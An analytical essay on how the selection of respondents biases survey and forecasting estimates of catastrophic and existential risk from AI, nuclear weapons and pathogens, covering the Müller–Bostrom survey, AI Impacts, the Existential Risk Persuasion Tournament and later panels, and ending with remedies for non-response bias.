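In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups to take a survey. They asked each person to assume that machines able to do most human jobs would one day exist, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
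|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |

Groups with higher response rates expected a worse future. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, so those participants knew who was asking. Müller and Bostrom assumed that most of the Greek researchers and highly cited authors had never heard of them.

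The mean across all replies was 18%. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied 42% of the replies, although they received only 20% of the invitations. Weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers the mean to about 12%. Counting only the two groups not recruited through the organisers' own conferences lowers it to about 7%. Both corrections assume that the people who replied were typical of their group, which is a strong assumption for the Greek group, where only 26 of the 250 people invited replied.

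Müller and Bostrom worried that people who didn't answer their survey might differ from those who did. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to reply. Three did. The two highly cited authors expected human-level machines sooner than their group had on average, and the third person's date fell between the median and the mean for the philosophy conference. This is slight evidence against the suspicion that non-respondents expect such machines later. But the published comparison covers only timing, not catastrophe, and the 25 who still didn't reply probably include the people the emails were meant to reach.

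Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part, but some other sceptics responded. The most cited authors received a letter requesting a reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". About 18% of all respondents ticked a box stating that no method would ever contribute to such machines. However, recipients of the letter were also told that the results would appear in Bostrom's next book, subtitled *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which gave them a fair indication of his views.

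18% is almost certainly too high as an estimate for AI researchers of the time. It is not known whether 6% and 8% are also too high.

### "The future of AI progress"

AI Impacts, the Berkeley group behind the 2023 survey, has tried harder than most to get answers from people with no interest in the subject. Its response rates were 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, when it wrote to about 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) cites an analysis suggesting that surveys sent to that many people usually get a response rate of about 10%, roughly what Field got.

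The 2023 survey invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and mentioned neither risk nor extinction. It offered $50, or the same amount to charity, for a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes. In a pilot, the team had offered the money to one group of about a thousand people and nothing to another. The paid group replied so much more often that the team extended the offer to everyone. Payment helps because it gives people a reason to answer that is unrelated to their opinion of AI.

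The disguise wasn't perfect, because the invitation named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, which had been in the news. In 2022 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, had tried sending it under different logos, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and under none. Every version got a response of 8–9% before reminders. AI Impacts suggests in its *FAQ* that the logos therefore made little difference, but admits that this wasn't a careful experiment. The logos could still have affected which people responded. For example, the institute's logo could have attracted a few worried people and put off the same number of sceptics.

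The team also looked up public information on 369 people who answered in 2023 and 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to reply, though those who did were about as worried as everyone else. People in Asia were 84% as likely as average to reply, which probably lowered the result, because respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction question, compared with 5% for those who studied in Europe or North America.

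Skipped questions had almost no effect in 2023. Of the people who answered anything, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even if everyone missing had been among the least worried, AI Impacts calculates, the medians would still be 5%. That defence is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished. (Critics sometimes object that just 149 people answered one of the 2022 questions on extinction. Most of the others never saw it, because the software gave each person a random selection.)

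The survey asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, to check whether activists had produced the overall median of 5%. Only 10.3% had thought about them "a great deal". Respondents who had thought about them a little or very little also gave a median of 5%, while those who had thought about them a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%.

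This is reassuring about people who have barely thought about AI risk, because those who fill in a form for $50 are probably much like those who delete the email. It is less reassuring about researchers who have thought about AI risk, decided that it's nonsense, and refuse on principle. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

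In 2023, 492 people opened the questionnaire and left without answering anything. AI Impacts points out that they could see only the first three pages, and that extinction first comes up on the third. Among those who answered, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction. If all 492 left because they thought the danger negligible, and would have given less than 5%, including them would lower that share to 49% and the median to just below 5%.

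The roughly 15,000 people who never opened the questionnaire matter far more. A reader called lilly, commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suggested that unconcerned researchers may not have opened it. By the formula above, if 48% of non-respondents would have given at least 5%, compared with 58% of respondents, fewer than half of the people invited would have done so. A gap of ten points is easy to imagine. It would overturn the headline majority but make less difference to the level of concern, since a median of 4% is hardly more comforting than one of 5%.

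Grace's 2024 survey invitation included a link for people to explain why they declined, and 12 out of tens of thousands used it. Two of the 12 wanted, among other things, to prevent the effects they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Lack of time is a harder reason to interpret. Someone more frightened of AI might have made time for the survey, but frightened people can also be too busy to answer. A safety researcher at an AI company who works through the weekend has little use for $50, and may see a questionnaire as a distraction from more urgent work.

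Wording changes the answers by about as much as non-response plausibly does. The 2023 survey gave each person one of three questions at random. The median was 5% for AI advances causing human extinction or a similar loss of power, and also 5% for this happening within 100 years. The median was 10% for "human inability to control" AI causing it. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so its probability should not be higher. Tversky and Kahneman found the same mistake among forecasters, who gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations than to a suspension alone.

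In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked AI Impacts' question about good and bad outcomes to authors from two of the conferences AI Impacts surveyed. About 20% of them took part, and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It seems unlikely that opinion dipped and then recovered. More probably, two well-run surveys of nearly the same people can differ by this much because of who happened to answer and what else the surveys asked.

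RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that existential risk was not the main worry for most of them. According to AI Impacts, which runs a competing survey, only 4% of the people the UCL team invited replied, and the team excluded about a fifth of the completed forms. Both surveys could still be right, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% probability and worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

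The AI Impacts medians are probably a little high, because people who refuse on principle are mostly sceptics. The shortage of Asian respondents pushes the other way, and nobody has measured either effect among non-respondents. A median of 2% among everyone invited would not be surprising, but 0.01% would be very surprising, because the respondents least interested in the subject also gave 5%.

AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as forthcoming. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The events of the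 intervening three years could easily explain the rise, but so could a different list of people or an invitation that revealed the subject. If 15% of the people invited responded and 55% of them favoured slowing or stopping, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 8% to 93%.

### Experts chosen by hand

Some organisers choose the experts themselves instead of sending mass mailings. They usually get more considered answers, but their choice of experts can skew the range of opinions more than non-response would.

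In 2005 Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, published forecasts from 85 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons. On average they put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 29%, of a major biological attack at 33%, and of a major radiological attack, such as a "dirty bomb", at 40%. Lugar had founded a programme with Senator Sam Nunn to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, and had spent more than a decade defending it. The political scientist John Mueller has long argued that nuclear terrorism is extremely unlikely, but few people on a list of career specialists will agree with him.

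Lugar's survey is therefore probably biased upwards. None of the three kinds of attack had happened by 2015, which is weak evidence that the forecasts were too high. If the average forecasts had been right and the three kinds of attack were independent, there would have been a 29% chance of no attacks.

The 2008 Oxford conference poll selected people at least twice, since respondents had to attend the conference and then fill in the form. Only about 13 seem to have done both. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, who wrote up the results, left out blank answers but warned that some might have meant zero. That could matter a good deal in a sample this small. If 13 people gave a number and four others left the box empty to mean zero, the median should be the ninth-highest answer instead of the seventh-highest. All of this pushes the poll's 19% estimate for extinction by 2100 upwards. The direction of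 the bias is clearer here than in any of the other surveys, but its size is the hardest to guess because nobody gave the same form to people who hadn't come to the conference.

The newest and largest hand-picked panel took part in a Delphi study reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds and see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons in between. Late in 2025, 272 experts went through three rounds on 24 AI risks, ranging from fraud to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, assuming governments and companies carry on as they are, was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

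Only people who had worked on AI risk could join the panel, and each expert rated the severity only of risks within their own expertise. The estimate for AI-driven inequality, for example, came only from people who had chosen to study it. The format may also have raised the estimates. Experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, and people tend to give more equal shares when they divide 100% among several categories.

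The threshold for "catastrophic" was also much lower here than in the XPT. An event qualified if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than that. The panel's estimates would therefore be badly misleading if read as estimates of existential risk, whoever its members were.

There are some reasons not to dismiss the panel. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which has no obvious stake in predictions of catastrophe, funded it. Not all the members came from the existential risk community. Stephan Lewandowsky, for example, is a psychologist who studies misinformation. The study also asked every expert to choose the three risks that worried them most, inside or outside their own field. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came eighth in that vote but only twentieth in the severity ratings, so in this case the people who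 knew the subject don't seem to have been more alarmed than their colleagues.

Saeri and colleagues accept that biases may have inflated the ratings, but report that the ratings broadly agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. This is a loose test, since an estimate of 10% would pass even if the right answer were 1%.

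## What happens when different groups answer the same question?

When a risk estimate comes from hand-picked specialists, it is hard to correct for how they were chosen because nobody knows how other people would have answered the same questions. To find out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) between June and October 2022. It asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts 59 questions, most of them about threats to humanity, and had them debate their answers.

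Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for further debate, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes. In the fourth and last stage, each team read what another team had written. Participants earned money for staying to the end, and more if they wrote persuasive reasons and accurately guessed other participants' forecasts, because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes.

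The organisers made an exception for pathogens because they worried that detailed written reasons could help somebody cause a pandemic. Participants instead estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction from disease in private surveys at the start and the end.

The table gives the median final answers for 2100. "Extinction" here includes any fall in the population to below 5,000. In the rows for single hazards, the experts are specialists in that hazard.

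| Hazard | Catastrophe, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes experts and superforecasters as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. In ratios, they are furthest apart on engineered pathogens, where the experts' median estimate of extinction risk is about a hundred times the superforecasters', compared with about eight times for AI and seven times for nuclear weapons. The pathogen ratio is also the least reliable. Only seven of the 14 biosecurity experts completed the final survey, so their median is one person's answer.

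### What a sixfold gap can mean

Each group's median is the true probability multiplied by that group's bias. The true probability is the same for both groups, so dividing one median by the other cancels it and leaves the ratio of their biases. For extinction from any cause, that ratio is six.

A sixfold gap could mean that the superforecasters are right and the experts are six times too high, or that the experts are right and the superforecasters are six times too low. Both groups could also be wrong: if the true risk is 1 in 10,000, the experts are 600 times too high and the superforecasters 100 times too high. Errors that both groups share, such as those from the pull of answering in percentages, don't affect the ratio. The gap proves only that the groups can't both be right. To learn more, researchers have to pick the groups differently and see whether the gap changes, or find questions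 whose answers can be checked.

### Who counted as an expert

The institute found its experts through advertisements, including one on the Effective Altruism Forum, and by writing to university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts said they had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 14 biosecurity experts included eight graduate students and one professor. When a reader asked whether these experts were more worried than the typical specialist, the institute replied that they probably were, and Williams edited the post on the pathogen results to warn that the experts did not represent the field. The institute added that it wasn't clear what list it could use to draw a representative sample.

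Setting aside everyone who had been to a meetup could lower the experts' median, but there is a limit to how far. In the most extreme case, every attendee gave a higher figure than every other expert. The median of the remaining 58% would then be the figure that 29% of the original group had fallen below. If attendance had nothing to do with people's answers, the median wouldn't move at all. (Attendance is a loose marker anyway, since somebody who went once out of curiosity counts the same as an organiser.)

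The answers on nuclear war suggest that the attendees did not simply absorb the movement's best-known numbers. Toby Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear weapons at about 0.1% over the next century, but the XPT's nuclear specialists gave 0.55% for extinction alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* also separates these specialists from 15 generalists in existential risk, who are presumably the experts with the closest ties to the movement. The generalists gave a 7.24% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, while the nuclear specialists and the experts in other subjects both gave 8%. Dropping the generalists would therefore not narrow the gap with the superforecasters, who gave 4%.

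A commenter under the announcement suspected a different selection effect. Superforecasters already spend their spare time on forecasting tournaments, so joining another was ordinary for them. It was a strange use of several months for a professor or laboratory scientist, and half of the experts who started didn't finish. The ones who stayed may have been unusually open to odd ideas, including the end of the world. The commenter suggested recruiting a third group of academics who work on unrelated subjects and are just as busy. If they also gave high estimates, the experts' estimates would partly reflect the kind of person who signs up. Nobody seems to have tried this, though it would be fairly cheap.

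### Agreeing about war and disagreeing about extinction

The gap on nuclear weapons depends heavily on how bad an outcome the question describes. These medians are for the end of 2030 and come from the same institute post. A parallel survey of about 480 college graduates represents the public.

| By the end of 2030 | Superforecasters | Nuclear specialists | Existential risk generalists | Public |
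|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 4% | 4.5% | 9% | 7% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity | 0.5% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 1% |

The specialists and the superforecasters nearly agree on how likely it is that somebody will use a nuclear weapon, but they differ by a factor of two on catastrophe and a factor of 20 on extinction. Only four specialists and five generalists answered the question about use. Dividing the third row by the second gives a rough idea of how likely each group thinks a nuclear catastrophe is to cause human extinction. The result is 0.2% for the superforecasters, 2% for the specialists, 3% for the generalists and 25% for the public.

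The institute thinks the disagreement is mainly about nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow if burning cities filled the upper atmosphere with soot. Some forecasters expected a severe nuclear winter even after a war between India and Pakistan, while others doubted that a global war would cause one at all. A few pointed out that most research on nuclear winter comes from people who have campaigned for arms control. They couldn't tell whether the research had led these people to campaign or the campaigning had led them to the research, so the argument over self-selection applies to the scientists as well as the forecasters.

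Few nuclear policy specialists are trained in atmospheric physics, and their estimates of the chance of war, which they do study, look similar to the superforecasters'. This makes it harder to attribute the whole gap in extinction estimates to the specialists' knowledge.

The pattern is similar for pathogens. The groups gave fairly similar answers about laboratory leaks and about the use of biological weapons by states and terrorists, but their estimates of extinction risk differed nearly a hundredfold. Williams suggests that one or both groups failed to connect their overall estimate with their estimates for particular routes to extinction. Or the experts may have had in mind a route that no question covered, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

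### Good at forecasting the next few months

The superforecasters were also a selected group. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most people earn the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency, and the rest by doing very well on a public forecasting site. Most evidence of their skill comes from forecasts one to six months ahead, as Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a later study of nuclear risk. Most things stay the same over a few months, so a forecaster who expects no change will score well.

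A short tournament can reward forecasts that are too low. Suppose it has ten questions about unlikely, unrelated events, each with a true chance of 5%. One forecaster says 5% every time and another says 1%. There is about a 60% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second forecaster gets the better score, although her forecasts were five times too low. With a hundred such questions, she would beat the first forecaster only about 12% of the time.

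The original tournament included about 500 questions over four years, so luck like this can't have produced many superforecasters. But 500 questions are far too few to distinguish a forecaster who gives rare disasters a 1 in 1,000 chance from one who gives them 1 in 100,000. The superforecasters' record is therefore very weak evidence of their accuracy in the range where they and the experts disagree.

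Some superforecasters were too sure. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a reanalysis of the raw data, reports 31 answers of exactly zero on four extinction questions, 25 of them from superforecasters. Nobody can know that the chance of human extinction is zero, although some who entered 0% may have meant only that it was negligible.

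Good forecasters identified in other ways seem to give higher estimates of AI risk. Another commenter under the announcement pointed out that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the platform Metaculus, which had both done very well in a yearly public contest, put the risk above the average superforecaster's figure. The commenter admitted that these were a handful of cases from an overlapping community, and that he shared their view. Even so, good forecasters don't necessarily give low estimates of AI risk.

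### Three months of argument

If the two groups had trusted each other's judgment equally, their estimates of extinction risk should have converged at perhaps 2 or 3%, but they hardly moved. Participants have offered many reasons for this, most of them practical.

One participant had never seen a comment thread, where replies arrive hours or days later, change anybody's mind about something so complicated, and had wanted to set up calls. Another recalled spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. His dozen teammates were mostly anonymous, and their notes were hard to read. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, thought that discussion had stopped being useful after a couple of weeks and that the organisers had spread it over too many questions. He wrote that many of his fellow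 superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as the same hype that had disappointed people before, and that he found no way to get them to look more closely.

A third participant blamed the way the teams were set up. The organisers first grouped experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, which may have given each group a side to defend before it met the other. He also thought the experts tended to rate the risks too high and the superforecasters too low, which is roughly what one would expect from how each group was selected.

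These complaints can't be the main explanation, because the Forecasting Research Institute later ran a much more intensive debate between worried and sceptical participants, and that barely moved them either. The failure to converge counts somewhat against each side's preferred explanation of the gap. Three months of discussion should have raised the superforecasters' numbers if the experts knew facts that outsiders hadn't heard, and the experts' numbers should have fallen sharply if they rested on mistakes that a careful generalist could point out. That leaves something participants brought with them, which fits the finding that those who rated one hazard as dangerous tended to rate them all that way.

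### Thirty-eight answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (counting each date separately) had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is well within chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But neither group's individual forecasters did better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

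Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and three standard tests of language models, the experts had given what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. This is closer to one win for the experts than four, because all four results reflect the same surprise, the speed at which large language models improved.

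The experts' advantage also reversed on climate technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only in AI. Perhaps specialists generally expect their own field to move fast, and the AI specialists in 2022 happened to be right.

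The error on AI matters for the risk estimates, though, because the superforecasters' low figure depended partly on their expectation of slow progress. They more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI when asked to suppose that machines would match humans across the board by 2070.

The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy on short-range questions was related to their long-range risk estimates. Every correlation was close to zero. This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters because of their track record, but it doesn't support the experts either. Because 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, the institute could easily have missed a modest relationship.

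Older forecasts suggest that whether specialists predict better than generalists depends on the subject. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) reviewed predictions that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would shift. Even that advantage would have disappeared if a nuclear war had broken out before 2022.

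### Asking the nuclear specialists again

The XPT had only 13 nuclear specialists, some of whom may have come through existential risk circles, so its results were weak evidence about the profession. In 2024 the institute tried again with a panel it had recruited in other ways. Williams and colleagues advertised through professional networks in nuclear policy, searched staff pages and the author lists of reports, and asked each person to name two people who would agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would disagree. They emailed 514 specialists. In total, 239 people registered an interest, 171 had enough experience, and 110 finished the first survey. Experts and superforecasters earned $525 on average.

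Participants estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among 41 superforecasters, and 10% among 401 members of the public. So the gap between experts and superforecasters persisted when recruitment had little to do with effective altruism, although the funding still came from Open Philanthropy. The result doesn't rule out self-selection into the profession.

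The gap also depends on which experts are counted. A quarter gave 1% or less, so removing the most worried two-fifths would nearly close it. Although the two groups gave different estimates, they mostly agreed on how nuclear weapons work in politics. They chose similar positions on whether deterrence is robust, whether a first strike would lead to retaliation and whether the world should disarm completely, with no statistically significant differences.

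The specialists tended to rate the risk from their own area slightly higher than others did. Those who had chosen to answer on the Korean Peninsula gave a median 28% chance that it would be the main source of a catastrophe, if one came, compared with 20% among everyone else. Specialists on Russia and NATO and on China and the United States also gave higher figures for their areas, but those differences could be due to chance. The India and Pakistan specialists gave the same figure as their colleagues. Korea specialists may know things the others don't, or may have chosen Korea because it frightened them. Either way, the effect is much too small to explain a fivefold gap.

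The forecasts of particular events by 2030 are more revealing.

| Event by 2030 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% |
| Another new state acquires nuclear weapons | 1% | 5% |
| A state deliberately detonates a weapon, other than in a test | 1% | 0.5% |
| A state launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack | 1.3% | 0.1% |
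| A weapon detonates by accident | 1% | 0.05% |
| A terrorist group or other non-state actor acquires a weapon | 1% | 0.3% |

Superforecasters gave some risks higher probabilities than experts did. They gave Iran a slightly better chance of getting nuclear weapons, and thought it five times as likely that some other new state would. The experts gave about 1% to five quite different events, including an accidental explosion and a new nuclear power, which seem unlikely to be equally probable. Many of the experts probably wrote 1% to mean "very unlikely", while superforecasters are more used to choosing among small numbers. If so, part of the gap between the groups comes from how people handle percentages, not from who is more worried. This can't explain the whole gap, because the XPT's nuclear specialists did give a probability as small as 0.02%.

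Superforecasters' answers also vary from panel to panel. In the XPT, they gave a 1.83% chance to nuclear weapons killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Two years later, with war continuing in Ukraine, another panel gave a 1% chance to an event about 80 times less deadly by 2045. The far deadlier event should have had the lower probability. A few of the forecasters were different and so was the date, but two panels of the same kind evidently can't estimate such a risk to within a factor of two.

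Specialists and lay people sometimes give similar estimates. In a 1997 survey that Williams and colleagues list, 11 nuclear experts gave a median probability of 29% that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within 50 years, and 23 non-experts gave a median of 30%.

### A panel for policymakers

For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute has run since June 2025, Murphy and colleagues instead sought the people officials would be most likely to consult about AI. They recruited 339: highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies, and policy experts from a range of organisations. Arvind Narayanan, who thinks that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, is one of the researchers behind the panel.

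The panel was chosen for prominence rather than an interest in extinction, and its gap with the superforecasters mostly closed. In the first three surveys, the two groups largely agreed about how fast AI would progress and spread, though the superforecasters expected slightly less. Economists, computer scientists, company staff and policy people also differed little. That counts against the idea that AI companies are mostly staffed by people who expect unusually fast progress, at least among staff willing to answer a monthly questionnaire.

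The experts still disagreed widely among themselves. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and a quarter put it below 30%.

Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with those from the following spring, on a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07. The median superforecaster now expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the public in 2037. These are mostly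 the same people answering twice, so a change in who replied can't explain the shift. The superforecasters were able to revise their views on AI once they had developments to observe, which the XPT's three months of argument hadn't provided.

The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median answers of 70% from superforecasters, 62% from experts and 35% from the public. Superforecasters, who had given the lowest figures for extinction, gave the highest for this smaller disaster. The public gave the lowest, although it had given higher figures than the specialists for nuclear catastrophe. The groups therefore can't simply be ranked from calm to worried. The public seems instead to avoid both ends of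 the scale, so that its small probabilities come out too large and its large ones too small.

The institute's summary gives medians only for the experts on the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. They said 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses fast enough to match the best humans at both mental and physical work. With fast progress, they put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15%, and the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI.

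These figures allow a rough test of whether the XPT's recruitment affected its estimates. An expert's overall estimate should lie between her answers for slow and rapid progress, so the panel's overall median should be between 2% and 10%. The XPT's AI specialists said 12% in 2022, and the four years of progress since then, which surprised nearly everyone, should if anything have raised that figure. The XPT group, recruited partly through existential risk organisations, therefore gave an estimate 1.2 to 6 times that of the panel of prominent people, as critics of self-selection would expect.

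## How can a study reduce the effect of who takes part?

About 500 people applied to take part in the XPT, and research assistants read the applications to decide who counted as an expert and in what field. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this was in many ways a convenience sample. He would have preferred to start with perhaps 2,000 people chosen by a definite procedure, then report which of them took part. Most remedies for selection work this way, and organisers have to choose them early because they won't have answers from the people who didn't take part.

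### Before anyone replies

Fixing the sampling frame means writing down a rule for whom to invite, such as everyone who published in certain journals last year, and inviting only those people. This stops organisers from filling a study with friends and friends of friends. Finding email addresses takes some weeks, and the rule brings in many people who have never thought about extinction. Choosing the rule still requires judgement. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at two conferences until 2022 and in six venues in 2023, and the median answers on extinction hardly changed, which is reassuring. Biosecurity has no obvious list to start from. A study could use two lists that probably lean in opposite directions, such as virologists and arms control specialists, and report both results.

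A sampling frame doesn't control who replies. Leaving extinction out of the invitation helps, because people can't decide whether to take part based on their views about it if they don't know it will come up. AI Impacts also asked half of its respondents about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. Leaving the topic out makes the invitation less candid, though, and people generally like to know what they are agreeing to. The method also works less well once a survey has been in the news.

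Paying participants also brings in people who don't care about the subject, and AI Impacts spent about $100,000 on such payments. Payment doesn't persuade people who refuse on principle, and it works less well for long studies, because few professors will give up four months for a few hundred dollars. Asking for less time may help more. Because half of the XPT's experts dropped out and most of those who stayed barely changed their answers, Karger decided that the institute's next study should be a survey, perhaps with a second survey later.

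Quotas guarantee a minimum number of people from each known camp, such as sceptics and worried people, which makes it possible to compare the camps. However, the organisers must decide what the camps are, and the quotas then determine the overall average unless the organisers correct for them afterwards.

The most powerful remedy is to follow up intensively with a random subsample of the people who didn't reply, using phone calls, much larger payments and a form cut down to the most important question. Organisers skip this remedy more often than any other. Suppose 1,000 people were invited to a survey like the earlier example, in which 15% responded and 40% of respondents put some risk above 10%. The organisers choose 85 of the 850 others at random and offer each $500. Sixty respond, and 20% of them put the risk above 10%. The estimate for everyone invited is then 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 20%,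 or 23%.

The 25 people in the subsample who still didn't reply each represent ten of the original nonrespondents, or together a quarter of the sampling frame. If none of them put the risk above 10%, the share of the whole frame who do is 18%. If all of them do, it is 43%. Without the subsample, the range was 6% to 91%. Sixty people are a small sample, so chance adds several points either way. The 60 payments cost $30,000, four times as much as paying all 150 original respondents $50 each. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried a cheaper version with personal emails and got three replies from 28 people.

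### While people answer

Organisers can collect each participant's estimate privately before showing them anyone else's. This counters anchoring and copying within the study, and little is lost because participants can still argue afterwards. The XPT did this, so we know that the superforecasters started at 0.5% for extinction from AI and ended at 0.38%. The method can't remove the influence of what participants read before the study. Beard and colleagues want existential risk researchers to make more use of Delphi studies. In those studies, the private first-round estimates are worth publishing alongside the final ones.

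Researchers can randomise the format by giving different people differently worded versions of a question. This shows how much the wording affects the answers, but not which wording is best, and each version gets fewer answers. Testing formats on events whose frequency is known helps to choose between them. Karger tried this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After he told her that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. One person's improved guess could be luck. Researchers who run such tests on many people can move gradually to questions with less certain answers, such as the chance of dying from lightning fifty years from now, and see whether the same format still works best.

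Short-range questions give organisers something to check. For the XPT's, the institute set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule, which is a rule under which people do best by reporting what they really believe. The commonest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). If someone believes the probability is p and reports q, her expected penalty is

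p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

A forecaster can only affect the last term of her expected penalty, which is zero when she reports the probability she believes. For rare events that term is tiny. If she believes 1% and reports 0.1%, she adds 0.000081 to her expected penalty, less than a hundredth of what she would add by reporting 50% when she believes 60%. So the bonuses discourage carelessness about ordinary events but give little incentive for care with the small probabilities on which experts and superforecasters disagree.

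### Paying people to predict each other

Organisers can't pay bonuses for accuracy about 2100. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed instead dividing good forecasters into two teams that can't see each other's work, and paying each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median.

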